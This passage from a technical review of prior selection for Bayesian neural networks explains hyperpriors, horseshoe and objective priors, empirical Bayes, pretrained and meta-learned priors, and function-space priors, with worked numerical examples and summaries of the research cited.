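which is a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. Fortuin gives the general version, in which a whole covariance matrix has a hyperprior. The Student-t has much heavier tails than the normal. A single weight is more than 5 from zero with a probability of about 1 in 130, compared with 1 in 1.7 million under N(0,1).

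In a large network, the bigger change is to the length of the weight vector. With a million independent N(0,1) weights, the probability that the average squared weight is 0.01 or less is roughly e^−1,800,000, so no realistic dataset could move the posterior there. Under the hyperprior, the density of v at 0.01 is e^−184 times its density at 1. With 50,000 images, a fit that raised the log-likelihood by about 0.004 per image would offset that factor. The user still has to choose p(v), but a poor choice does far less harm than a poor choice of fixed variance.

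The benefit depends on the weights sharing v. If each weight has its own variance, drawn independently from the same hyperprior, the average squared weight of a large network is again close to a fixed value, here 2.

A hyperprior on the scale also can't fix the rest of the prior. In a ReLU network without biases, the scale affects only the size of the outputs. Giving each layer its own scale adds little because the outputs depend only on the product of the scales.

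### The horseshoe prior

The horseshoe prior combines a shared scale with an individual one:

θᵢ ~ N(0, τ²σᵢ²), τ ~ C⁺(0, b₀), σᵢ ~ C⁺(0, b₁).

C⁺(0, b) is the half-Cauchy distribution, with density 2/[πb(1 + σ²/b²)] for σ ≥ 0. Half of its probability lies below b, but 6 percent lies above 10b. The shared τ can therefore pull most weights close to zero while a few large σᵢ allow their weights to remain far from zero.

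In the one-weight example, with one observation y at x = 1 and a noise variance of 1, the posterior mean for a given τ and σ is (1 − κ)y, where κ = 1/(1 + τ²σ²). If τ and b₁ are 1, the prior density of κ is U-shaped, like a horseshoe, with peaks at 0, where the posterior mean equals y, and at 1, where it is 0. An N(0,1) prior gives a posterior mean of y/2, which is 0.25 for y = 0.5 and 2.5 for y = 5. The horseshoe prior gives 0.17 and 4.6, so it shrinks the small observation more and the large one less.

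To select inputs, one gives all the weights from input i the same σᵢ. If the posterior for σᵢ is concentrated near zero, the network hardly uses that input. A geneticist with readings for 3,000 genes may well believe that only a few dozen matter, without knowing which. People can hold this belief because inputs, unlike hidden units, stand for known quantities. Fortuin mentions genomics studies that used knowledge of the signal-to-noise ratio to set priors of this type.

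The selection is less reliable when inputs are correlated. If two genes always rise and fall together, the data can't show which one matters, and an approximation that covers only one peak of the posterior may drop either. Applying the prior to hidden units can also compress a network, but the result depends on the inference method. Trippe and Turner's mean-field approximation disconnected units without justification from the data, even with a normal prior.

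Another option is a prior that treats hidden units differently from the start. In *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, Carter and Sell (2025) use a prior in which the weight from unit j of one hidden layer to unit i of the next has variance σ²/(ij)^α, with α above 1. If α = 2, the weight between the tenth units of two layers has one ten-thousandth of the variance of the weight between the first units. Choosing this prior doesn't require knowing what unit 10 does, because the prior itself gives that unit a minor role. Swapping two units changes the prior density, which reduces the number of equivalent peaks in the posterior. The evidence so far is limited to small problems, as Carter and Sell tested partly Bayesian versions on 100 noisy points from a sine curve and on a dataset about the age of abalone.

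### Objective priors

Statisticians have long looked for rules that produce a prior from the likelihood alone. The best known is Harold Jeffreys's, which sets

p(θ) ∝ √det I(θ),

where I(θ) is the Fisher information. Its attraction is that the answer doesn't depend on how one writes the parameters. In the earlier example of a slope between 0 and 1, a flat prior on the slope and a flat prior on its square led to different predictions. With normal noise, Jeffreys's rule gives a flat prior on the slope whichever of the two one starts from.

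The rule fails for the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x. The gradient of f is (w₂x, w₁x), so with a noise variance of 1 the Fisher information is the average of x² times the matrix with rows (w₂², w₁w₂) and (w₁w₂, w₁²). The determinant of this matrix is w₁²w₂² − w₁²w₂² = 0, so the prior is zero for every setting of the weights, and no constant can make it integrate to one. The same happens in any network with a rescaling symmetry.

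Tanh networks don't have that symmetry, and their determinant is usually positive, but computing it is impractical. For the classifier with 79,510 weights, the matrix has 6.3 billion entries, and a sampler would need the determinant of a new matrix at every step.

Reference priors, developed by José Bernardo and James Berger, maximise the amount we expect to learn from the data. With several parameters, the user must separate the parameters of interest from "nuisance" parameters, and nobody can say which of a network's weights are of interest. Fortuin concludes that these approaches are often intractable in Bayesian deep learning.

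### Choosing the prior by marginal likelihood

Empirical Bayes chooses the prior that gives the training data the highest marginal likelihood. If ψ stands for the prior's adjustable parameters, such as its variance, one maximises

p(D|ψ) = ∫ p(D|θ) p(θ|ψ) dθ.

In the one-weight example with y = 2 at x = 1 and the prior N(0, τ²), the marginal distribution of y is N(0, 1 + τ²). The density at y = 2 is highest when 1 + τ² = 4, so τ² = 3 and the posterior mean is 1.5. But if y had been 0.5, the density would be highest at τ² = 0. The prior and posterior would then both put all their probability on a slope of 0, based on one noisy observation. The method needs many weights or observations to inform each parameter of the prior.

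MacKay's work in the early 1990s applied this idea to networks, using the Laplace approximation for the integral. His update for the prior variance is

τ² = ‖θ_MAP‖²/γ, with γ = Σᵢ hᵢ/(hᵢ + 1/τ²),

where the hᵢ are the curvatures of the negative log likelihood in its principal directions. Each direction that the data determine well adds nearly 1 to γ, and each direction about which they provide no information adds 0. If the 79,510-weight classifier has 1,000 training images, γ is at most 10,000. Dividing by γ instead of by the number of weights stops the undetermined directions from dragging the variance towards zero.

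MacKay's procedure retrained the network after each update, which would be too expensive for modern networks. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, update the prior during training instead. They approximate

log p(D|ψ) ≈ log p(D, θ*|ψ) − ½ log det(H/2π),

where θ* is the current setting of the weights and H is the Hessian of the negative log posterior. The first term rewards fit. The second penalises solutions that need precise weights. Each layer has its own prior variance, starting at 1. In their image experiments, the algorithm paused every ten epochs, or passes through the training data, to take 100 gradient steps on these variances. To keep the determinant affordable, Immer and colleagues treat layers as independent or keep only the diagonal of H. MacKay had called diagonal approximations "no good", but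 they worked well here, especially for convolutional networks.

With the tuned prior, a convolutional network reached 80.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.4 percent when cross-validation chose the prior. A residual network improved from 83.7 to 86.1 percent, though the comparison network used settings from an earlier paper. Data augmentation removed the gap in accuracy. Training took about twice as long as usual. The MAP estimate under the tuned prior matched or beat the Bayesian methods with cross-validated priors on six of eight small regression datasets. In those tests, the gains came from choosing a better prior and not from averaging. The worst failure was on a dataset of 308 yacht measurements, where one version of the method had a test loss of 5.89, compared with 1.01 for a cross-validated Laplace approximation.

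Immer and colleagues also used the marginal likelihood to compare architectures. Across about 40 networks per dataset, its rank correlation with test accuracy was 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On a dataset of clothing images, the correlation was 0.69. The CIFAR networks ranged from 1 to 110 layers and from 2 to 64 in width, which probably made many of the comparisons easy.

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, object that the marginal likelihood answers the wrong question. It measures how probable the training data are under the prior, whereas users want to know how well the posterior predicts new data. The product rule makes the difference visible:

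p(D) = p(D₁) p(D₂|D₁) p(D₃|D₁,D₂) …

The early factors are predictions made with almost no data. A vague prior scores badly on them even if the model learns quickly and predicts well afterwards.

The table in the first section of worked examples had 100 observations at x = 1 with an average of 2. For these data, the marginal likelihood is 137 times higher under the prior N(0,1) than under the absurdly wide N(0, 10⁶). Yet the posterior means are 1.98 and 2.00, and if the true slope is 2, the wide prior gives the slightly better estimate. Lotfi and colleagues likewise point out that the marginal likelihood can differ greatly between models with identical predictions.

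They report that the marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with how well trained networks generalise, and that choosing priors by it can cause both underfitting and overfitting. As a partial remedy, they propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early factors. In the example, the full marginal likelihood favours the narrow prior by 137 to 1. If the first ten observations also average 2, leaving out their factors changes the odds to 1.1 to 1 in favour of the wide prior.

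*A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural Networks"*, a 2024 post on the blog track of the ICLR machine learning conference, questions how well this remedy works in deep learning. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge Lotfi and colleagues' findings but still consider the marginal likelihood a reasonable way to select models. Immer and colleagues' results support that view for tuning a few variances. Lotfi and colleagues' objection is more serious for comparing architectures, because a difference in marginal likelihood may reflect only how vague each prior was.

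### Pretrained weights as a prior

Most large networks today start from weights that someone has already trained, so one option is to centre the prior on those weights. Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo (2019) do this with a method called MOPED in *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes*. They first train an ordinary network, then give each weight a normal prior with the trained value as its mean and a variance of 1. They then run mean-field variational inference, starting from the trained values. The table shows the resulting accuracies.

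| Dataset | Ordinary network | Mean-field, random start | Mean-field with MOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 (video) | 85.1% | 2.9% | 86.7% |
| UrbanSound8K (audio) | 81.7% | 14.3% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (images, ResNet-20) | 91.1% | 87.8% | 91.6% |

MOPED clearly makes variational inference work better in very large networks. It is less clear that the prior is responsible, because MOPED also changes where the optimisation starts. For a weight with a trained value of 0.05 and an initial standard deviation of 0.005, the Kullback–Leibler penalty under an N(0,1) prior is 4.80. Moving the centre of the prior to 0.05 reduces the penalty by only 0.001, since a prior with variance 1 has almost the same density at 0 and 0.05. For weights of this size, most of the improvement probably comes from the starting point.

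In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) use a different dataset to learn the shape of the prior as well as its centre. They take a network trained on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs, and record its weights as they continue training it. They use these recorded weights to estimate the mean μ and covariance Σ of a normal distribution. The covariance describes which combinations of weights can change without harming performance on ImageNet. The prior for a new task is then N(μ, λΣ), where λ is chosen using held-out data from that task. Any new layers get an ordinary zero-mean normal prior.

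The covariance Σ has to be multiplied by λ because the two tasks differ. More ImageNet training data would make Σ smaller, but it wouldn't make us equally certain about the best weights for flowers. For a normal posterior dominated by its data, multiplying the covariance by 1,000 is like counting each ImageNet picture as a thousandth of a picture. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that setting λ too low did much more harm than setting it too high.

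In the image classification experiments, Bayesian averaging with the learned prior did best, followed by a point estimate with the same prior. Ordinary fine-tuning came third, ahead of both methods with zero-mean priors. The learned covariance consistently beat a spherical one with the same mean, and much of its value came from correlations between weights. The gain was small on a test of labelling each pixel in a photograph, where the standard overlap score rose from 73.2 with ordinary fine-tuning to 74.2.

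Averaging helped more with the learned prior than with the default one. This qualifies an earlier argument by Wilson, a co-author, that averaging deserves more attention than the prior. The learned prior can supply information about combinations of weights that the new task's data don't determine, whereas a default prior would add only its arbitrary width. But the learned prior covers only one peak of the ImageNet posterior, and it requires a related task with plenty of data.

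### Learning a prior from many datasets

Meta-learning looks for a prior that suits every dataset in a related collection, such as rainfall records for many different days, whereas pretraining uses one large dataset. Rochussen and Fortuin (2026), in *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks*, use meta-learning to study how Bayesian neural networks behave when the prior fits the task. Evaluating a candidate prior requires a posterior for every dataset in the collection, so they train a system that computes an approximate posterior for a new dataset in one pass.

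It works through the network layer by layer. If the weights of all the earlier layers are known, the last layer is a linear regression on the outputs of the layer before, and its posterior has an exact formula. The hidden layers would have one too if somebody supplied target values for their units. Rochussen and Fortuin train a small inference network for each hidden layer to supply them. For every training pair (x, y), it returns a target value for each hidden unit and a noise variance for that target. If the weights into a unit have the prior N(μ, Σ), their posterior is N(m, S) with

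S⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹ + ΦᵀΛΦ and m = S(Σ⁻¹μ + ΦᵀΛt).

Here Φ contains the inputs to the layer, t the targets and Λ the inverse noise variances. The formula is the one-weight calculation in matrix form. With a prior of N(0,1), an input of 1 and a target of 2, a noise variance of 1 gives the posterior N(1, 0.5), as before, while a noise variance of 100 gives N(0.02, 0.99). The inference network can therefore give an example almost no influence on a layer's weights by assigning it a large noise variance. The system draws weights from the layer's posterior, computes the layer's outputs, then does the same for the next layer. Because each layer's posterior depends on the weights drawn for earlier layers, the approximation can represent correlations between layers.

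Training adjusts the inference networks and the prior's means and covariances together. Each dataset is split into a context part D_c, which the system learns from, and a target part with inputs X_t and outputs Y_t, which it has to predict. The objective is the average over datasets of

log q(Y_t | X_t, D_c) + log p(D_c) − KL(q(θ|D_c) ‖ p(θ|D_c)).

The first term rewards good predictions. The second is the marginal likelihood, which rewards a prior that makes the observed datasets probable. The third penalises the gap between the approximate and exact posteriors. The last two terms combine into the usual variational objective, so training never has to compute either separately. In practice, the prior tended to stay near its standard starting point on some tasks when training used only the variational objective. Training with only the prediction term either produced poor models of the data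 or became numerically unstable.

Rochussen and Fortuin first checked the approximation on data generated from a known prior, where they could estimate the exact marginal likelihood. Their method came close to it, while mean-field inference and a normal approximation that allowed correlations between all the weights did much worse. They suggest that the targets for the hidden units help by steering each layer towards one of the many equivalent peaks.

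They then trained priors on sawtooth curves, step functions, simulated heart signals and handwritten digits. Functions drawn from the learned priors were almost indistinguishable from the synthetic training functions, and many of the sampled digits were recognisable. All of these priors were normal distributions over weights. Normal priors can therefore describe quite specific families of functions, so the bell shape of N(0,1) is not its main problem. But they need suitable means and covariances, which no one could have written down by hand.

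They next tested whether the choice of inference method still matters when the prior is good. They compared six methods, including mean-field inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, under standard and learned priors. Three tasks were synthetic. The fourth was predicting rainfall around Switzerland with no observations from inside the country, so predictions there depended heavily on the prior. The learned prior almost always improved predictions, but large differences between the methods remained. The comparison may somewhat favour their own method, because they trained the prior jointly with it. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that a better prior would make crude approximations good enough.

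A learned prior can overfit the collection of datasets, just as weights can overfit a single dataset. To prevent this, Rochussen and Fortuin fix part of the prior at its standard setting and train only the rest, starting with the earliest layers. In one test, they learned the prior from two datasets, one of male abalone and one of female, and predicted the ages of infant abalone. Training 80 percent of the prior worked best, and training all of it caused overfitting. In a test with ten datasets about cells, the best share was 50 percent. Choosing this share requires some data but no beliefs about the weights.

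Doubling the width of every layer multiplies the method's computation by about 16. The method also needs several related datasets, and Rochussen and Fortuin say that finding a good prior from a single dataset remains an unsolved problem. Fortuin's earlier review mentions a partial substitute for related datasets. If one knows that rotating an image shouldn't change its label, one can create artificial tasks from rotated images and learn a prior that reflects this.

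Prior-fitted networks require no distribution over a predictor's weights. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes how engineers train a transformer on many synthetic datasets drawn from a chosen prior. Given a new dataset, the transformer directly outputs an approximate posterior predictive distribution. The prior can be any program that generates datasets, which is often easier to write than a density over weights. The predictions can be poor if real data are unlike anything the program generates.

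### Whether the data count twice

A prior is supposed to describe what one knows before seeing the data. Critics object that using the same data to determine the prior counts the evidence twice and makes the posterior too confident.

The simplest version of the mistake is to use the posterior as a new prior for the same observation. With the prior N(0,1) and the observation y = 2 at x = 1, the posterior is N(1, 0.5). Using the observation a second time gives N(1.33, 0.33). After 100 rounds the result is N(1.98, 0.01), the same as 100 separate observations averaging 2 would give.

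MOPED has a milder form of this problem. Ordinary training on the single observation gives a slope of 2, so the prior is N(2,1) and the posterior is N(2, 0.5). Two independent observations of 2 with a flat prior would give the same posterior. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues avoid the problem by learning the prior from other data. They argue that this is entirely principled as long as the prior and the likelihood don't come from the same labelled data, since every informative prior rests on data of some kind. Using the posterior from one dataset as the prior for another is ordinary Bayesian updating. Their method does use held-out data from the new task, but only to choose a single number, λ.

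Empirical Bayes does use the same data, and its defenders reply that it approximates a hierarchical model in which no double counting occurs. In the full model, the prior's parameters ψ have a hyperprior, and

p(θ|D) = ∫ p(θ|D,ψ) p(ψ|D) dψ.

This calculation uses the data once, through the joint posterior for θ and ψ. Empirical Bayes replaces the average over ψ with the single best value of ψ. The two methods give similar results when the data determine ψ precisely, as they may when thousands of weights share one variance. They differed greatly in the example with y = 0.5, where the best variance was zero but many others were almost as plausible.

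Krishnan and colleagues also describe empirical Bayes as an approximation to a hierarchical model, but this defence doesn't suit MOPED, which sets a separate prior mean for every weight and so has as many prior parameters as weights. Maximising the marginal likelihood over every mean and variance would collapse the prior onto the weights that fit the training data best, because the marginal likelihood is an average of the likelihood and can't exceed its maximum. MOPED avoids this only because it fixes the variance at 1.

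In *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (2020), Fong and Holmes give another reason to think that empirical Bayes doesn't simply reward fitting the same data twice. They prove that the log marginal likelihood is equivalent to a form of cross-validation. This form holds out p observations, predicts them from the rest, and averages the log scores over every possible held-out set and every value of p, so no observation helps to predict itself. However, trying enough priors can overfit a cross-validation score too. Fortuin notes that the marginal likelihood failed to prevent overfitting when researchers used it to train large networks inside the kernel of a Gaussian process.

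PAC-Bayes theory offers a reply that doesn't require the prior to be a belief. A standard bound applies to networks drawn at random from a distribution q over weights. With probability at least 1 − ε over the choice of n training examples, for every q,

average true error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(q‖p) + log(2√n/ε)) / 2n].

The distribution p is called a prior, but it is only a reference point, and a bad choice makes the bound loose without making it false. One must choose p without looking at the n examples used to compute the bound, but one can learn it from half the data and compute the bound on the other half. If n is 50,000, ε is 0.05 and the divergence from a default prior is 5,000, the second term of the bound is 0.22. If a prior learned from half the examples reduces the divergence to 100, the term falls to 0.05, even with only 25,000 examples left for the bound.

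Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy showed in 2018 that p may even depend on the same examples if it is chosen by a differentially private procedure, meaning that changing any one example hardly affects the outcome. The bound then has an extra term to account for the dependence. These results justify learning a prior from data if the aim is a low error rate on inputs like those in the training set. They don't guarantee that the posterior's probabilities are calibrated, and they don't cover unfamiliar inputs.

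## Putting the prior on functions

People often know something about the function a network should compute, even when they can't say anything useful about its weights. A climate scientist knows that the carbon dioxide concentration over Hawaii rises from year to year and follows a similar cycle within each year. A doctor expects the risk of many diseases to rise with age. A function-space prior expresses such beliefs directly, as a distribution over functions.

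The usual choice is a Gaussian process, because the parameters of its kernel are easy to interpret. Tran, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning*, use the kernel

k(x,x′) = α² exp(−‖x − x′‖²/l²).

Here α is the standard deviation of the function at any input, and the lengthscale l sets how quickly the function can vary. If l = 1, outputs at inputs 0.5 apart have a correlation of 0.78, and outputs at inputs 2 apart have a correlation of 0.02. Other kernels produce functions that repeat with a fixed period.

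### A periodic signal with a gap

Suppose the true signal is cos(2πx), which repeats every unit of time. Someone measures it at x = −1, −0.75, −0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with noise of variance 0.01, and happens to get the exact values 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and 1. They want to predict the signal at x = 0, where the true value is 1, but they have no measurements between −0.5 and 0.5.

For the default weight prior, take a very wide network with one hidden layer of M ReLU units. The hidden weights and biases have variance 1, and the output weights have variance 1/M. The earlier formula for the infinite limit extends to this case if we treat the bias as an extra input that always equals 1:

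k(x,x′) = [|x − x′| + (π − φ)(1 + xx′)]/2π,

where φ is the angle between the vectors (x, 1) and (x′, 1). For the periodic prior, take f(x) = a cos(2πx) + b sin(2πx), with independent N(0,1) priors on a and b. The exact posteriors give these predictions:

| Prior | Posterior mean at x = 0 | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Network, output weights N(0, 1/M) | −1.45 | 0.12 |
| Network, output weights N(0, 100/M) | −1.96 | 0.63 |
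| Periodic function | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The signal falls as it approaches the gap from either side, and the predictions under both network priors keep falling inside it. The true value is about 21 standard deviations from the first network's mean. Widening the prior on the output weights makes the uncertainty more reasonable, but the prediction is still wrong by nearly five standard deviations.

The periodic prior does well here because we chose it knowing the answer. If the real curve were U-shaped, with a minimum of −2 at x = 0, the six measurements could be exactly the same. The periodic prior would then be wrong by 60 standard deviations. We can't tell from the data which curve is right, so someone has to know whether the signal repeats, which is at least a question an expert can answer.

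### Fitting a weight prior to a Gaussian process

Tran and colleagues keep an ordinary prior over the weights but tune it until the network's functions resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process. They draw functions from both the process and the untrained network, and compare their values at a set of inputs called measurement points. The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A second network is trained for a number of steps to estimate this distance, and the algorithm then adjusts the weight prior slightly to reduce it. These two stages alternate until the prior stops changing. The researchers use the training labels only after this, when they sample from the posterior with a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

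With a single measurement point, only the scale of the output has to match the target. The 1,000-unit network described earlier had an output standard deviation of 22.4 under N(0,1) weights. If the target is 1, reducing the standard deviation of the output weights from 1 to 0.045 matches it. With several points, the correlations between outputs also have to match, and changing the weight variances does not affect these correlations in a ReLU network without biases.

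Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. They matched two kinds of weight prior to a Gaussian process: a normal prior with a separate variance for each layer, and a hierarchical prior, which puts a distribution on those variances. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Network | Deep ensemble | N(0,1) | Matched normal | Hierarchical, unmatched | Hierarchical, matched |
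|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 76.5 |
| PreResNet20 | 87.8 | 85.3 | 86.9 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| VGG16 | 82.0 | 81.5 | 83.3 | 86.0 | 87.0 |

The matched hierarchical prior did best on all three networks. But for VGG16, letting the scale vary raised accuracy by 4.6 points, and matching the Gaussian process added only 1 more. Much of the benefit therefore came from a hyperprior on the scale, which requires no beliefs about functions.

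Matching takes much less computation than searching for good variances by trial and error. Tran and colleagues used cross-validation to compare 6,561 combinations of four prior variances for a small network, which took more than a day on 512 processor cores. The search found slightly better settings than matching did, but they say matching can run on a four-core laptop.

Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2024), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, address the correlation problem by also learning the activation function. They replace ReLU or tanh with a flexible curve, such as a ratio of polynomials, and tune its shape along with the weight variances. They treat the function values as jointly normal, which is approximately true for a wide network, so they can compute the Wasserstein distance from a formula, without a second network. Learning the activation alone generally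 did not give a good match, but learning both the activation and the variances was clearly better than learning the variances alone. With this method, a network with one wide hidden layer matched or beat Tran and colleagues' deeper networks, including a version with a much more complicated weight prior.

Both methods control the prior only at the measurement points. On a one-dimensional problem, a hundred points can cover the whole range of interest. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and Tran and colleagues compared functions at only 32 training images at a time, so they had little direct control over what the prior implied for unfamiliar images, where the choice of prior matters most.

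### Inference on functions

Another approach drops the weight prior and compares the posterior directly with a prior over functions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, start from the usual variational objective but define both distributions over functions:

E_q[log p(D|f)] − KL(q(f)‖p(f)).

The network still has random weights, but they serve only to generate functions for q. Sun and colleagues prove that the divergence between two distributions over functions is the supremum, over all finite sets of inputs, of the divergence between their output distributions at those inputs.

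This supremum is often infinite. If one Gaussian process has twice the amplitude of another but is otherwise identical, the divergence from the smaller to the larger is 0.81 for one input, 8.1 for ten and 807 for a thousand, and it grows without limit. For a finite network, the divergence can be infinite even on a finite set of inputs. The outputs of a network with 50 weights cannot all vary independently at 51 inputs, so the possible outputs form a surface with no volume in 51-dimensional space. An ordinary Gaussian process gives this surface a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite.

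Sun and colleagues got a usable objective by fixing the number of measurement points. They first tried choosing the points where the divergence was largest, but these tended to lie close to the training data, so nothing made the network follow the prior elsewhere. A mixture of training inputs and random points from the region where they wanted predictions worked better. In a test with 20 points from the curve y = x³, the predictions of mean-field inference over weights changed drastically with network size, while those of the function-space method were consistent across the larger networks.

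Fixing the number of points makes the objective computable, but its value then depends on how many points the user chooses and where they are. *Functional Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) describes an alternative by Rudner and colleagues, who approximate the network as linear in its weights so that the prior and posterior over functions are both normal. If both come from distributions over the same network's weights, the divergence between them cannot exceed the divergence between those weight distributions, so it is finite whenever the weight divergence is. However, the user again has to supply a prior over weights.

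Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, avoid the divergence altogether by extending the Laplace approximation. They train a network to minimise the usual loss plus a penalty for functions that are implausible under a Gaussian process with mean μ. At a set of context points C, the penalty is approximately

½ [f(C) − μ(C)]ᵀ K⁻¹ [f(C) − μ(C)],

where K is the matrix of prior covariances between the points. Take two points with prior mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The penalty is 0.53 if the outputs are both 1, but 10 if one is 1 and the other −1. A periodic kernel gives points one period apart a correlation of 1 or close to it, so it heavily penalises functions that fail to repeat.

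This penalty alone doesn't generally define a probability distribution over weights. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₁w₂x, a standard normal prior on the slope gives the penalty ½(w₁w₂)². The integral of exp(−½w₁²w₂²) over both weights is infinite, because the weights that give similar slopes cover an infinite area. Cinquin and colleagues therefore linearise the network around its trained weights and ignore directions in weight space that don't change the function. The resulting posterior covers only functions that the linearised network can represent. A periodic prior will not add oscillation inside a gap in the data if those functions cannot oscillate there.

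In *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) ran a test close to the worked example. They trained a three-layer tanh network with 50 hidden units on noisy samples of sin(2πx), then plotted the uncertainty from an ordinary Laplace approximation, FSP-Laplace with a smooth kernel, and FSP-Laplace with a periodic kernel. The plots show how the kernel changes the uncertainty, but they give no scores for the function-space versions. Cinquin and colleagues report that their method, FSP-Laplace, improved results on tasks with plenty of prior knowledge and was competitive on regression and classification tasks without it.

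### Weight priors from Mercer kernels

Mercer's theorem breaks a kernel into a sum of basic shapes φₙ, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λₙ. A function drawn from the Gaussian process is a sum of these shapes in random amounts, and λₙ is the variance of the amount of shape n. Alberts and Bilionis (2026), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, use this to write a density over the weights of any sufficiently smooth network:

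log p(θ) = −½ Σₙ cₙ(θ)²/λₙ + constant, with cₙ(θ) = ∫ f(t,θ) φₙ(t) dt.

The integral cₙ measures how much of shape n the network's function contains. A network has low prior density if its function contains much of a shape that should be rare. Alberts and Bilionis estimate the integrals at random inputs and choose a random subset of the shapes at each step. They use two separate batches of inputs for the two factors of cₙ², because squaring one noisy estimate gives a result that is too large on average. The sampler adds random noise to each noisy gradient step. The computation per step grows in proportion to the number of weights, and the sampler never inverts a large matrix.

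One test of the prior used Brownian motion, a random path with sharp changes at every scale. Brownian motion can be written as a sum of fixed shapes with random weights, and the first 20 shapes account for about 99 percent of its variance. Networks drawn from a prior that used only those 20 still missed the finer movements. With 1,000 shapes, the distribution of the networks' outputs was statistically indistinguishable from that of Brownian motion at most times. Networks with one wide hidden layer matched best, and adding layers made the match worse, which is a drawback for deep learning.

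In a second experiment, Alberts and Bilionis forecast two years of carbon dioxide measurements from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii after training on the previous four years, or 48 data points. Their prior had a rising mean and a set of sine and cosine waves based on an approximately annual period. The forecasts kept the annual cycle, and the uncertainty grew with distance from the data. They compared their network with one that had independent normal priors on its weights, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior because the architectures also differed. Their network had an input layer made of sines and cosines and a single layer of 1,500 units, while the other had three ordinary layers of 64 units. The input layer alone could have helped their network continue the cycle. They show the two forecasts as plots, without scores.

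The method also requires known eigenfunctions. For the kernel that Tran and colleagues used, the calculations became unstable after about 100 terms. Shapes left out of the sum receive no penalty, so only the architecture and the data constrain them. Because the density depends on the weights only through the function, it has an infinite integral in the two-weight network, as the FSP-Laplace penalty does. Even where it can be normalised, functions that many weight settings produce are more probable than they would be under the Gaussian process. Alberts and Bilionis find that the match improves with width, up to a point, but they have not proved that it becomes exact.

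### Consistency conditions

Some beliefs are awkward to express with a Gaussian process. Its values are jointly normal, so a process that makes risk likely to rise with age will usually still give some probability to a fall. Jospin and colleagues describe a more flexible option, in which the user writes a function C(θ,x) that measures how badly a network with weights θ breaks a rule at input x. The prior becomes

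p(θ|D_x) ∝ p(θ) exp[−(1/n) Σₓ C(θ,x)],

where D_x stands for the n training inputs and the sum runs over them. To favour a risk that rises with age, C could be zero where the prediction rises and proportional to the rate of decline where it falls. If a network breaks the rule at a tenth of the inputs, with C = 50 at each, the average is 5 and its prior density shrinks by a factor of about 150.

The same formula can encourage periodicity if we set C(θ,x) = 60[f(x + 1,θ) − f(x,θ)]². The measurement at x = −1 then contributes 10[f(0,θ) − f(−1,θ)]² to the average. With the wider network prior from the gap example, this term alone moves the prediction at x = 0 from −1.96 to about 0.6, closer to the true value of 1.

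Multiplying by an ordinary weight prior p(θ) also prevents infinite integrals. As long as C is never negative, the new density is at most a constant times p(θ), so it can be normalised. The prior now depends on the training inputs, though not on their labels, which departs from the usual assumption that inputs alone carry no information about the weights.

The user chooses the strength of the penalty, and enough data can outweigh it. If the rule is a law of physics, the user may want a much larger penalty or an architecture that always satisfies the rule.

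*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applies a similar combination to a network that learns a differential equation for a ship's movement. One penalty keeps the distribution over weights close to a weight prior, and another uses a Gaussian process kernel to favour smooth dynamics at a fixed set of points. One option is to place more of these points near turns and slowdowns, where assumptions about smoothness are most informative.

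### Simulators as priors

Experts in engineering and biology often have a simulator, which encodes much more specific knowledge than a lengthscale or a period. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) introduces SIMPEL, a method that uses simulators as function-space priors. SIMPEL draws a function from the prior by running the simulator with plausible values for its unknown parameters, such as the mass and length of a pendulum. It then adds a draw from a Gaussian process to account for effects the simulator leaves out, such as friction.

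They draw many such functions, fit a normal distribution to their values at a set of measurement points, and use this distribution to train a group of networks. Training moves each network towards functions that are plausible under both the prior and the data, while a repulsion term keeps the networks from all becoming the same.

In a small test, networks were trained to fit a sine-like curve from only two data points. With normal priors on the weights, the networks had trouble fitting even those two points. With a general Gaussian process prior, they fitted the points but were inaccurate and very uncertain elsewhere. SIMPEL was accurate across the range, with much narrower uncertainty, but the simulator in this test produced sinusoids, so the prior was close to ideal.

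A harder test used a radio-controlled car that had to learn to park in reverse at high speed. The simulator was a simple model of a car's motion that ignored tyre behaviour. SIMPEL needed about half as many practice runs as the same learning method without the simulator. In the pendulum experiment, leaving out the Gaussian process made the predictions worse when there was plenty of data, apparently because the simulator could not represent the pendulum's full behaviour. The car and pendulum results are good evidence that function-space priors help when they contain real knowledge, even when the simulator is not exactly right.

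### Images and text

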